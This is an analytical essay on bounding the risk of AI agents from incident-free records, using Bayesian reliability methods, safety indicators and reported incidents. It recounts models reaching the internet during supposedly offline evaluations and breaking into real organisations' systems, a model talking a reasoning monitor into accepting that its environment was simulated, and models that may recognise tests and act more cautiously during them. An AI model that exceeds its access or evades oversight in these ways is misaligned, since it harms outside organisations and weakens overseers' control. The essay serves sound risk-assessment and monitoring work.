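Even with perfect monitoring, a clean record can prove very little about a rare catastrophe. At 100,000 tasks a year, the company's threshold of 1 in 1,000 requires a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per task. To show this from the record alone, the company would need 300 million clean tasks, which would take 3,000 years. Makers of autonomous vehicles face a similar problem. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study found that a vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher,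 which also follows from the rule of three.

Records are more useful for supporting one ceiling within a longer argument. The company's original bound assumed that the agent follows at most 1 hostile instruction in 20. A record of 60 attacks would be enough to support that figure if the agent resisted them all, and about 95 would be enough if one succeeded.

### When the mix of tasks changes

The bound of 10⁻⁴ applies to tasks drawn from the same mix as the 30,000. Suppose that 1 per cent of those tasks, or 300, had internet access, and that the company now plans to allow it for 20 per cent. If tasks with internet access are riskier, the agent will fail more often overall, even if it is as reliable as before on each type of task.

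Let uᵢ be the old share of task type i, vᵢ its new share and fᵢ the failure rate on that type. If the failure rates stay fixed, then

new rate = Σ vᵢfᵢ = Σ (vᵢ/uᵢ) × uᵢfᵢ ≤ (largest vᵢ/uᵢ) × Σ uᵢfᵢ = (largest vᵢ/uᵢ) × old rate.

The new rate is therefore at most the old rate times the largest ratio of new share to old share. The ratio is 20 for internet tasks and 80/99, or about 0.8, for the others, so the company has to multiply its bound by 20, which gives 2 × 10⁻³.

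This is the right answer if all the danger lies in the internet tasks. The record contains only 300 internet tasks, so the rule of three bounds their failure rate at 1 in 100. Internet tasks make up one fifth of the new tasks, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 2 × 10⁻³. Gathering more internet tasks is therefore the quickest way to tighten the bound.

| Incident-free record | Internet tasks in the record | 95 per cent bound for the new mix |
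|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tasks of the old mix | 300 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 600,000 tasks of the old mix | 6,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 30,000 tasks of the new mix | 6,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 30,000 tasks of the old mix and 5,700 further internet tasks | 6,000 | 10⁻⁴ |

The last row uses a more general rule, in which the bound is three times the largest ratio of vᵢ to the number of past tasks of type i. Under this rule, the company can restore the bound with 5,700 tests, because its record on ordinary tasks is already long enough. The tests would have to resemble the internet tasks that users will set.

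A clean record gives no bound for a task type with no past exposure. If the company lets the agent send email for the first time, the old share is zero and the ratio is infinite. An agent that would leak data in every email would have the same clean record, because it had never sent one. If email tasks make up 5 per cent of the new mix, the company can conclude from its record only that they add at most 5 percentage points to the failure rate. A few trials hardly help, since the exact 95 per cent bound after three clean tasks is still 63 per cent. Until the company has run many more trials, the bound has to rest on something other than the record, such as a rule that the agent can write only to colleagues.

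The choice of task types matters as much as the arithmetic. If the 300 past internet tasks only fetched documentation from a few approved sites, and the new ones will browse the open web, the failure rate for "internet tasks" won't stay fixed. The company should treat open browsing as a separate type, one for which it has no past tasks. Dividing tasks more finely makes the assumption of fixed rates more plausible, but leaves fewer past tasks in each type.

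### Updating the profile during operation

The company planned its change, so it knew the new mix in advance. Often the mix drifts with use, and somebody has to measure it. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, designed a method for measuring it with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The engineers divide driving situations into bins and give each bin a failure probability of 1/(2 + t), where t is the number of tests it has passed. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the average failure rate after those tests if every rate was equally likely before them. They weight each bin's probability by its share of real driving, and multiply by the frequency and severity of a critical event such as a burst tyre.

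All the vehicles report the situations they meet, and a central system updates each bin's share. If the resulting risk exceeds a set limit, the system works out which bins need more tests. Bins whose share has fallen need no more. For each of the others, the most efficient total number of tests is proportional to the square root of the bin's share, so rare situations get more tests than they would if tests were allocated in proportion to share.

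In a simulation with 200 bins, Haensel and colleagues moved the fleet between two cities with different street patterns, Chandigarh and Lübeck. The system needed almost no extra tests while the fleet stayed in its first city, many during the move, and fewer again once the profile settled. A fixed number of additional tests per cycle kept the risk under the limit at first, but the risk eventually exceeded it. Adding further tests whenever the estimate exceeded the limit solved this.

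The method has weaknesses as a way of maintaining a bound. Its formula gives an average, although the paper describes an upper bound on risk, and it does not allow for the tests being unrepresentative by chance. With the new mix, the estimate for the company's record would rise tenfold, from about 7 × 10⁻⁵ to about 7 × 10⁻⁴. The rise is a useful warning, but the new estimate is only about a third of the 95 per cent bound.

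The update also adds new counts to all the old ones, which slows its response to a sudden change. If the company's next 3,000 tasks came from the new mix, the pooled record would give an internet share of 2.7 per cent when the current share was 20 per cent. Haensel and colleagues suggest giving old data less weight but leave that to future work. They also acknowledge that unforeseen events correspond to bins with a count of zero. The model therefore gives these events almost no chance of occurring, so its estimate will look most reassuring just before the agent meets one.

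### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses only the record. The company may also have good reasons, such as the design of its container, to expect a low failure rate. Bayesian inference can combine these reasons with the record. The assessor expresses their beliefs before testing as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

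Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. An assessor might defend the claim "I am 90 per cent sure the rate is at most 1 in 100,000", but not a curve that gives a probability to every possible rate. With no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on the parts of the curve that the assessor made up.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend. In the simplest version, this is a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some low value ε. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the assessor uses the one that least supports the conclusion.

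Suppose the conclusion is that the rate is at most b, where b is larger than ε. The prior must place probability θ at or below ε. The worst place for it is exactly at ε, since of all the good systems, one with that rate is the least likely to produce a clean record. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies above ε, and its worst place is just above b. There the conclusion is false, but only barely, so a clean record is still fairly likely. A lower rate would make the conclusion true, and a higher one would fit the record less well. After n tasks without failure, Bayes' theorem gives

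confidence in b = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁵, b = 10⁻⁴ and n = 10,000, the first term is 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and the second is 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037, so the confidence is about 96 per cent. The rule of three would require 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent bound of 10⁻⁴, although its 95 per cent has a different meaning.

Suppose a change in the environment leaves the assessor only half sure that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵, so θ = 0.5. The same 10,000 tasks then give a confidence of about 71 per cent, and the record would have to grow to about 34,000 tasks to restore the confidence to 96 per cent. Both figures assume that the old tasks are still relevant. If they aren't, n goes back to zero and the confidence is θ, or 50 per cent.

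Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the death rate that RAND had used for autonomous vehicles. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10 per cent sure at the start, the distance rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

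The saving therefore comes from θ, so the bound is only as reliable as the reasons for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. They also note that no amount of incident-free driving can support a claim below ε, because the assessor has not specified how the probability is distributed below that level.

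A prior chosen as the worst case for one claim may not be the worst for another. Calculating the chance of getting through the next 1,000 tasks without a failure requires a different prior from calculating confidence in a bound. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the wrong one errs towards optimism. Salako and Muhammad solve the problem for future success by treating each prior that fits the assessor's beliefs as a separate inference problem and deriving a general formula for the worst answer among them.

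More cautious assumptions about the failure rate can require much more evidence. Under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, software must handle 4,602 demands without failure before it has a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46. Salako and Muhammad kept that prior's probabilities for three ranges of the failure rate but assumed the worst within each range. In one of their examples, this raised the requirement to 46,861 demands. If one demand failed, the requirement was 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst-case assumption.

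They also found that a single failure can reduce the worst-case chance of future success to zero, no matter how many successes there have been. This happens when the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into only two ranges. The worst prior then puts all of the lower range's probability on a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out, and all of the upper range's probability on a rate close to one. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is probably very reliable but not perfect.

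### Using old evidence in a new environment

To represent a new environment, Zhao and colleagues ask for a second number, φ, which is the assessor's confidence that the failure rate there is no higher than in the old environment. This is less crude than changing θ by hand. In their example, a vehicle has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, which is just enough for 95 per cent confidence in the bound there. The manufacturer wants to make the same claim for City B.

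| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further clean miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None |
| 99 per cent | About 19 million |
| 80 per cent | About 170 million |

With a doubt of 1 per cent, City B needs more than a quarter of the original mileage. With a doubt of 20 per cent, it needs far more driving than City A did, even though the manufacturer already has a clean record from City A. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had direct reasons to be 90 per cent sure of a very low death rate in City A, but has only a comparison for City B. If the same reasons apply directly to City B, the assessor should say so and may not need the comparison.

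Oddly, a longer clean record in City A also increases the driving needed in City B beyond a certain point. In the worst case, a very long clean record suggests that City A is exceptionally safe, which is consistent with City B being less safe and having a rate just above the acceptable one. This is the possibility that the assessor had not ruled out.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven in a city through the winter and will continue in summer. Adverse conditions make up 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter, and 80 per cent confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 10⁻⁴. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence in a bound of 10⁻³ is 84 per cent without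 the winter record and about 90 per cent with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds progressively less confidence, because the assessor's doubt that summer is no worse than winter limits how much the winter record can contribute.

The ratio rule would be much less conservative here. If failure rates within adverse and normal conditions were the same in both seasons, the largest ratio of new share to old would be 91/86, and the winter bound would rise by only 6 per cent. The two methods differ because the ratio rule assumes these rates are fixed, while the assessor in the Bayesian example allows a 10 per cent chance that summer is worse for some reason. An analyst who isn't sure that the task types capture everything relevant should expect the right bound to lie somewhere between the two results. The seasonal example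 also assumes that the vehicle's software doesn't change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to add software updates later, and for an AI agent these often coincide with changes in the environment.

Gradual expansion can limit the harm while new evidence comes in. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a manufacturer deploys in stages. At each stage, the manufacturer calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance of operating safely for a fixed period ahead, and safe operation during that period supports the next stage. The company could similarly raise internet access from 1 to 2 per cent of tasks, which would at most double its bound, and wait for more incident-free internet tasks before expanding further.

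### When tasks are not independent

All these calculations multiply the chances of success on separate tasks, which is valid only if the tasks are independent. If the 30,000 tasks came in 300 sessions, and the tasks in a session always succeeded or failed together, the company would have only 300 independent pieces of evidence, and its bound would be 1 in 100.

An assessor may not know whether tasks are linked in this way. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to include that uncertainty in the calculation. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure follows another. When a failure is more likely after another failure than it is overall, successes and failures come in clusters. In the extreme case, either every test succeeds or every test fails.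 A system with a failure rate slightly above 10⁻⁴ would then have a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing all its tests, however many there were.

At first, clean tests raise confidence almost as much as they would if the assessor were certain of independence. But if the assessor allows any chance of clustering, however small, the worst-case confidence eventually peaks and then falls towards zero as the clean record grows. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Allowing for the opposite possibility, that a failure makes the next one less likely, has no visible effect when there are no failures.

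In the earlier company example, the assessor gave a 10 per cent chance to a failure rate just above 10⁻⁴. Suppose they now assign half of that 10 per cent to a system whose tasks all succeed or fail together. After 10,000 clean tasks, confidence in the bound is 92 per cent instead of 96. It peaks just below 93 per cent at about 22,000 tasks and drops to 11 per cent by 500,000. A good system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ should have failed about five times in 500,000 independent tasks. Since the assessor never claimed that the rate was lower than that, a flaw in the testing becomes the better explanation for the absence of failures. For instance, the tests might be too easy, or the software that checks the results might be missing failures.

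Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found an exception for software that may contain no faults, such as a simple protection system in a nuclear plant. A perfect system never fails, so a clean record of any length is unsurprising. If the assessor is 70 per cent sure that the software is perfect and sees a 5 per cent chance of clustering, the confidence rises to about 93 per cent and stays there. Salako and Zhao say that vehicle software based on machine learning cannot be expected to be free of faults, so this exception is little help with AI.

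They also found that a record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a record with none. Isolated failures among many successes show that the tests can detect failures and that the outcomes are not fully dependent on each other. The assessor then needs many more successes to compensate for each failure, and more still if the failures came in a row, but confidence can rise towards 100 per cent.

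The falling curve means that beyond some point a company would learn more by checking the tests than by running more of them. For example, it could plant known failures and see whether the monitoring finds them. The model links each outcome only to the one before and assumes that the link never changes, so it cannot represent a software update that adds a fault halfway through the record.

### What makes AI agents harder

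Runs of an AI agent are unlikely to be independent because they usually share the same model, instructions and tools. A single weakness can affect thousands of tasks in the same week. Methods designed for agents still tend to assume independence. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, assumes it in its proofs about how many runs an assessment needs.

Agents also make many attempts at long tasks, and the same test results can support very different claims depending on what happens when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that divide a dangerous task, such as acquiring computing resources, into milestones. Testers start the agent at each milestone and check whether it can complete that step. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. At 97.5 per cent confidence,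 these results still allow a success rate of about 9 per cent per milestone. At that rate, the chance of completing all four in one uninterrupted run is about 6 in 100,000.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results show that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as an attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. Giving the agent a way to save its work would therefore cut the number of attempts the bound covers by a factor of 17, even with the same model and test results. A tester who records only "no successes in 40 tests" omits whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure, which is needed to tell which limit applies.

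The calculation also requires that the agent's chance of success at each milestone in real use never exceeds its chance in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests do not check it. A hidden common cause can violate it. Suppose that in 10 per cent of campaigns the agent has found a leaked password that lets it pass every milestone, and in the rest it passes none. A tester who makes a single attempt per fresh campaign would measure a 10 per cent success rate at each milestone. For a task with two milestones, multiplying these rates gives a 1 per cent chance of completion, but the true chance is 10 per cent.

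Adversaries cause a different problem because they choose their tasks, whereas the rule of three treats tasks as random draws from a stable mix. If 1 request in 100,000 gets past the agent's defences, random use may produce a long clean record, but an attacker who finds that request can send it every day and tell others about it. The ratio rule works poorly here because the share of such requests can rise from almost nothing to as high as the attacker can push it, and past exposure to them may be zero. An analyst can limit how many requests an attacker sends, or estimate the failure rate from determined attempts to break the agent, but an incident-free record from ordinary use doesn't support either number.

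The methods also assume that a test and a real task of the same type have the same failure rate. That may be false if the model can recognise a test. Tests and real tasks then belong to different types, even if they look alike to the tester, so even 30,000 clean results from tests alone would give no bound on the failure rate in real tasks. Records from live use avoid this problem, but they cannot bound the failure rate in situations that have not yet arisen, such as the first time the agent comes across an administrator's password.

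## Checking whether the environment is still as assumed

The hypothetical company with the coding agent has written down what would falsify each premise behind its bound, but someone still has to notice when that happens. A supplier may announce a new model, but a misconfigured container comes with no announcement, and the agent can keep completing its tasks as usual after the bound has stopped applying.

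### Turning a premise into an indicator

Aviation has long used safety performance indicators, and researchers have more recently proposed them for checking the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe an indicator as a metric, a level it should or should not reach, and an exposure over which to measure it. For a self-steering aircraft, one indicator is that it runs off the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations. Many indicators track a single premise or safeguard, so their alarm level differs from the threshold, which limits the risk itself.

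In its risk bound, the company assumes that at most 1 task in 1,000 contains a hostile instruction, and its best guess is 1 in 10,000. The metric is the number of tasks in which its scan finds such an instruction, which the company could count over 10,000 tasks, or about five weeks of use. It should expect to find about one such task if its best guess is right, and about ten if the rate has risen to 1 in 1,000.

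An alarm set at a count of five would go off 97 per cent of the time if the rate were exactly at the ceiling, compared with 54 per cent for an alarm set at ten, which may seem the more natural level. Five is also the smallest count at which the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000, so from that point the scan no longer supports the ceiling. False alarms would be rare, because at the best-guess rate the count would reach five only about once in 27 years.

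These figures assume that the scan finds every hostile instruction. If it finds only half, an alarm level of five would miss a rate at the ceiling 44 per cent of the time. Lowering the level to two would bring detection back to 96 per cent but would cause about one false alarm a year. The company therefore needs to plant known examples and see how many the scan finds before it can choose a level.

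It should also specify the response in advance. The person named on the premise list could have one working day to read the flagged tasks, rule out a fault in the scan and find where the text came from. If the instructions are genuine, the analyst must replace the ceiling before anyone relies on the bound again.

An assumption that allows no exceptions takes less arithmetic to check, because one violation is enough to disprove it. The company's container is supposed to have no network connection, so a script can try to reach an outside server at the start of every task and raise an alarm if it succeeds. The script has to run inside the container that the agent uses, under the same settings, because a test of a similar container could miss the fault. If the script connects, the task can end automatically before the agent starts work.

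### What an alarm leaves open

In 2015, Denney, Pai and a colleague proposed dynamic safety cases, in which monitoring results lead to changes in the safety argument. Denney and Pai now say that in this and similar approaches, a failed indicator suggests which part of the argument has become invalid, but not how much the risk has changed. The company would have this problem if its network probe succeeded. Its bound would rise 100,000-fold because nothing would support the last ceiling, but the real risk might have risen by anything from almost nothing to that full amount.

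Denney and Pai connect each indicator to a numerical model of the risk. Their goal is dynamic assurance, meaning continued, justified confidence that a system in operation is still at the approved level of risk. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to judge its distance from the centre of the runway. If the network's estimates go wrong, a backup should disengage it. The backup worked in 24 of 32 flight tests in poor conditions, or 75 per cent. Denney and Pai set the indicator slightly above that, at no more than two failures in ten taxi operations in the same conditions.

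In the example, the operators want aircraft to clear the runway faster, so they let the aircraft stray further before the backup steps in. The backup then fails in four of the next ten operations. Adding these ten results to the test results gives 30 successes in 42, which lowers the backup's estimated reliability to 71 per cent. The failures also show that the runway markings were obscured at least four times, so the estimate of how often that happens rises from 5 to 6.7 per cent. Together, these changes raise the model's estimated chance of running off the side of the runway from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵, a risk ratio of 1.49. The risk stays in the category "low", and Denney and Pai suggest that the change to the backup may be acceptable.

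The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how easily such an indicator can mislead. If the backup still worked 75 per cent of the time, there would be a 47 per cent chance of more than two failures in ten operations, so the alarm alone is weak evidence that anything has changed. The obscured markings are much stronger evidence. If they occurred in 5 per cent of operations, the chance of seeing them in four or more out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000. Conditions have more likely changed, in which case the true risk ratio could be far above 1.49, because the update averages the ten new operations with the equivalent of 200 old ones.

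If the operators also delay the emergency braking, the estimated chance of an overrun rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the approved level, although no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this practical drift. People loosen one safeguard after another to improve performance, and the lack of accidents hides the rising risk. They recommend counting failures against the original requirement even after the operators have relaxed it. For example, if the company adds ten websites to its agent's approved list, it should keep counting visits to those sites as departures from the list the bound assumed.

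An analyst can calculate the risk ratio only with a numerical model. Denney and Pai's software currently runs the model on single best values, without their uncertainty, and they have not yet dealt with structural changes to the safeguards, such as replacing one. A developer whose bound is a judgement that an AI model "cannot" do something has no numerical model to update with the new measurement.

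### Evaluations that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic gives its Claude models exercises in simulated networks to test how well they can attack computer systems. It runs these tests without the safeguards it adds to its public products, to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. The decision to leave out the other safeguards therefore relied on the assumption that the environment was offline.

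In some environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, the prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. In several runs, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew the machines were connected.

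The earliest of the three incidents in the July report happened in April 2026. Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had found the three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. US Representative Casar's office wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

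Anthropic had most of the evidence it needed in its own records. In all four runs of one evaluation, the model's written reasoning eventually identified its target as real, and the transcripts had been available since the runs ended. Anthropic names several checks that would have exposed the problem sooner, including testing every path to the internet before an evaluation and monitoring the logs while it ran. A probe like the company's would have tested those paths. The prompt's statement that there was no access was no substitute for this test, because a prompt doesn't change the network settings.

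The first search for such incidents covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. The AI agent that did the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

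Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, with no others of similar or worse severity. This second search was much wider, and recovering the known cases is a useful check on it. But four cases are too few to show that a search rarely misses anything. A search that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four 5 per cent of the time. The designers also knew what those four looked like, so planting new examples of different kinds would be a better test.

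Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its live blocking monitors did so reliably. A set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward missed one, because the model had argued that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted the argument. An indicator for a premise about the environment should therefore come from the environment where possible, such as a record of outgoing connections, which does not depend on the model's conclusions.

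### What to count as exposure

The two searches seem to give very different incident rates. Three incidents in 141,006 runs give a 95 per cent upper bound of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, by the Poisson calculation used for the company's tasks. Four in 481 million give about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 3,000 times lower.

The lower number doesn't mean that the environments were safer than they first appeared, because the 481 million transcripts included training runs, records of subagents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Adding transcripts in which no incident could have occurred lowers the measured rate and the bound without changing the risk.

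The figure of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ isn't the rate in the misconfigured environments either. One partner built the environments for all four incidents, and most of the 141,006 runs may have had no comparable fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 runs had the fault.

| Exposure | Incidents | 95 per cent upper bound | Same bound applied to 10,000 further runs with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts | 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ per transcript | 0.0002 incidents |
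| 141,006 evaluation runs | 3 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per run | 0.55 incidents |
| 1,000 runs with the fault (invented figure) | 4 | 9 × 10⁻³ per run | About 90 incidents |

The bounds differ in the last column because that column applies them to a different mix of runs, as happened with the company's internet tasks. Here, though, nobody knew which runs were the risky type.

The number of incidents also depends on how an incident is defined. The four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of one evaluation attacked the same company. Counting each run as an incident would raise the July bound from 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, but it would treat four consequences of one mistake as independent events.

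The rate is clearer when split into the chance that an environment has an open connection and the chance of harm if it does. Any estimate of the first depends on how many environments and partners someone has checked, and thousands of runs in one environment are little evidence about the next. Evidence on the second comes from a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with a similar fault and no solution within the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these results because it simulated the exercise and chose the conditions to resemble the incidents. They are still a much better starting point for bounding the harm from an open connection than a rate of two in a hundred million.

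### A safeguard missing for eleven months

Anthropic also made a false assumption about its safeguards against biological weapons. It uses classifiers, automatic filters that block a model from helping to build such weapons. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where people employed through outside vendors converse with models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the report's figures.

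About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors were responsible for vetting these people, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

The cause was a software flag meant for internal use that switched off both blocking and logging, so an indicator based on the classifiers' own records would have looked normal. For instance, if the company tracked the share of logged requests that were blocked, the unfiltered requests would be missing from both the number blocked and the total.

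Comparing the number of exchanges the models answered with the number the classifiers screened could have revealed the gap. The two counts would have differed by about 400,000 a day, since 133 million exchanges went unscreened over eleven months. The count of answered exchanges has to come from a system that the flag doesn't affect, such as the records of computing use. Alternatively, a tester could use each route to the model to send a harmless request that the classifiers should block, and check that they block it.

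After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

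Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. The review is decent evidence about what happened, if the model that did the flagging was good at it. Finding no misuse in 133 million exchanges gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per exchange, and finding none by 50,000 people gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per person. But neither figure is a useful bound on what would happen if the gap reopened, because most of those people didn't know the filters were off, and an attacker who did know would have had a reason to apply for the job.

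The Next Web also quotes Anthropic as saying the discovery made it think other similar problems were more likely. In Ord and colleagues' formula, this raises the chance that the safety argument itself is flawed. Anthropic had published its risk rating in February, while the gap was open, and later revised it.

In another failure on the same platforms, most of the delay came from detection. A few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. The access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. A faster response would have shortened the exposure by at most 90 minutes, while a daily check that detected the misuse could have shortened it by weeks.

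### What indicators miss

An indicator has to track a stated assumption, and there was none about the feedback platforms. Anthropic's February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so nobody had a reason to ask whether the classifiers covered them. Such omissions are easier to find by listing every route by which anyone, including contractors, testers and the developer's own staff, can reach the model than by starting from a list of hazards. The next step is to check which safeguards run on each route.

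Outside partners belong in that inventory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after the evaluation incidents, reports that the company now sets requirements partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A network probe would have confirmed that the environment was as intended but missed the false assumption, which was about how the model would behave in it.

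Some hazards are absent from the list because nobody has seen them yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company used internally on a limited scale. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access. It then built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring that follows a whole run instead of single actions. Limited use revealed missing premises while exposing fewer people than a public release would have.

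*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses a reasoning model to read conversations, infer from users' reactions that something has gone wrong, and try to diagnose it. The method is a useful supplement to indicators because nobody has to specify the failure beforehand. But it can find only problems that leave some trace in a user's response. The Claude evaluations had no user in the conversation, and the organisations that Anthropic reached had seen nothing to react to.

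The hardest case for monitoring would be a model that keeps learning from its users. At present, developers normally train a model, fix its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), evaluate it and deploy it. Memory and document search can change a fixed model's inputs, but an operator can delete a harmful document. With continual learning, the weights change during use. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* said that continual learning had not arrived at scale and was some way off for frontier models.

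The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object, often with good reason, when it refuses a request, and it gradually refuses less. It may also learn to recognise the style of a test and behave more cautiously during tests. Nobody has attacked the system, changed a setting or released a new version, so indicators designed to detect those events would not be triggered.

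An incident-free record loses much of its value if the agent keeps changing. If the company's agent completed 30,000 clean tasks but its weights changed after every 1,000, the current version would have completed at most 1,000 of them. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its theft rate would be at best 3 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. To count the earlier tasks, the company would need an argument that the updates had not made the agent worse, much as a manufacturer of self-driving cars needs an argument for applying a driving record from one city to another.

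The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would limit how far a model may change from the version that evaluators tested and trigger a new evaluation if it changes further. These bounds would help check the assumption that the tested and deployed models are the same. Choosing what to measure is difficult because a small change in the weights could have a large effect on one dangerous behaviour, while comparing answers detects changes only on the questions in the test. Repeated testing can also teach the model to pass. Testers could avoid that by using a copy that doesn't learn, but the live model would continue to change during the tests.

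Developers could also check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact after each update. This could give an earlier warning than behavioural tests, but methods for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns are not yet mature. Until they are, a developer who wants to keep an existing bound can limit how often the weights change and test each new version before releasing it.

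## How nuclear safety screens new information about hazards

Monitoring produces more information than anyone can fully analyse, and most of it makes little difference to the risk. Someone therefore has to screen it by quickly deciding whether each item could matter enough to need full analysis. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has the most developed written procedure for this, which its staff use to screen information about earthquakes, floods and storms that could damage a reactor.

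### Why the NRC chose continuous assessment

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in March 2011, an NRC task force recommended a rule that would make reactor operators reconfirm their earthquake and flooding hazards every ten years. If a hazard had grown, the operator might have to strengthen the plant. The NRC's staff concluded they could achieve the same aim without a new rule. They considered existing practice generally effective, but nobody at the agency was systematically looking for new information about natural hazards and assessing it promptly. To fill this gap, the staff wrote an internal instruction, LIC-208, which took effect more than eight years after the accident and was published as the NRC's *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information* (2019).

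The NRC's own specialists do most of the work under LIC-208. They ask an operator for information or action only after showing that a finding could be significant. A continuous process can pick up a new earthquake model soon after publication, whereas under a ten-year rule the model might go unreviewed for most of a decade. But the ten-year rule would have required someone to re-examine each hazard even if nobody had noticed new information about it.

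### How LIC-208 works

The staff first collect information from other agencies such as the US Geological Survey, from scientific meetings, and from experience at the plants. They keep it in a database alongside the documents that describe each site's hazards.

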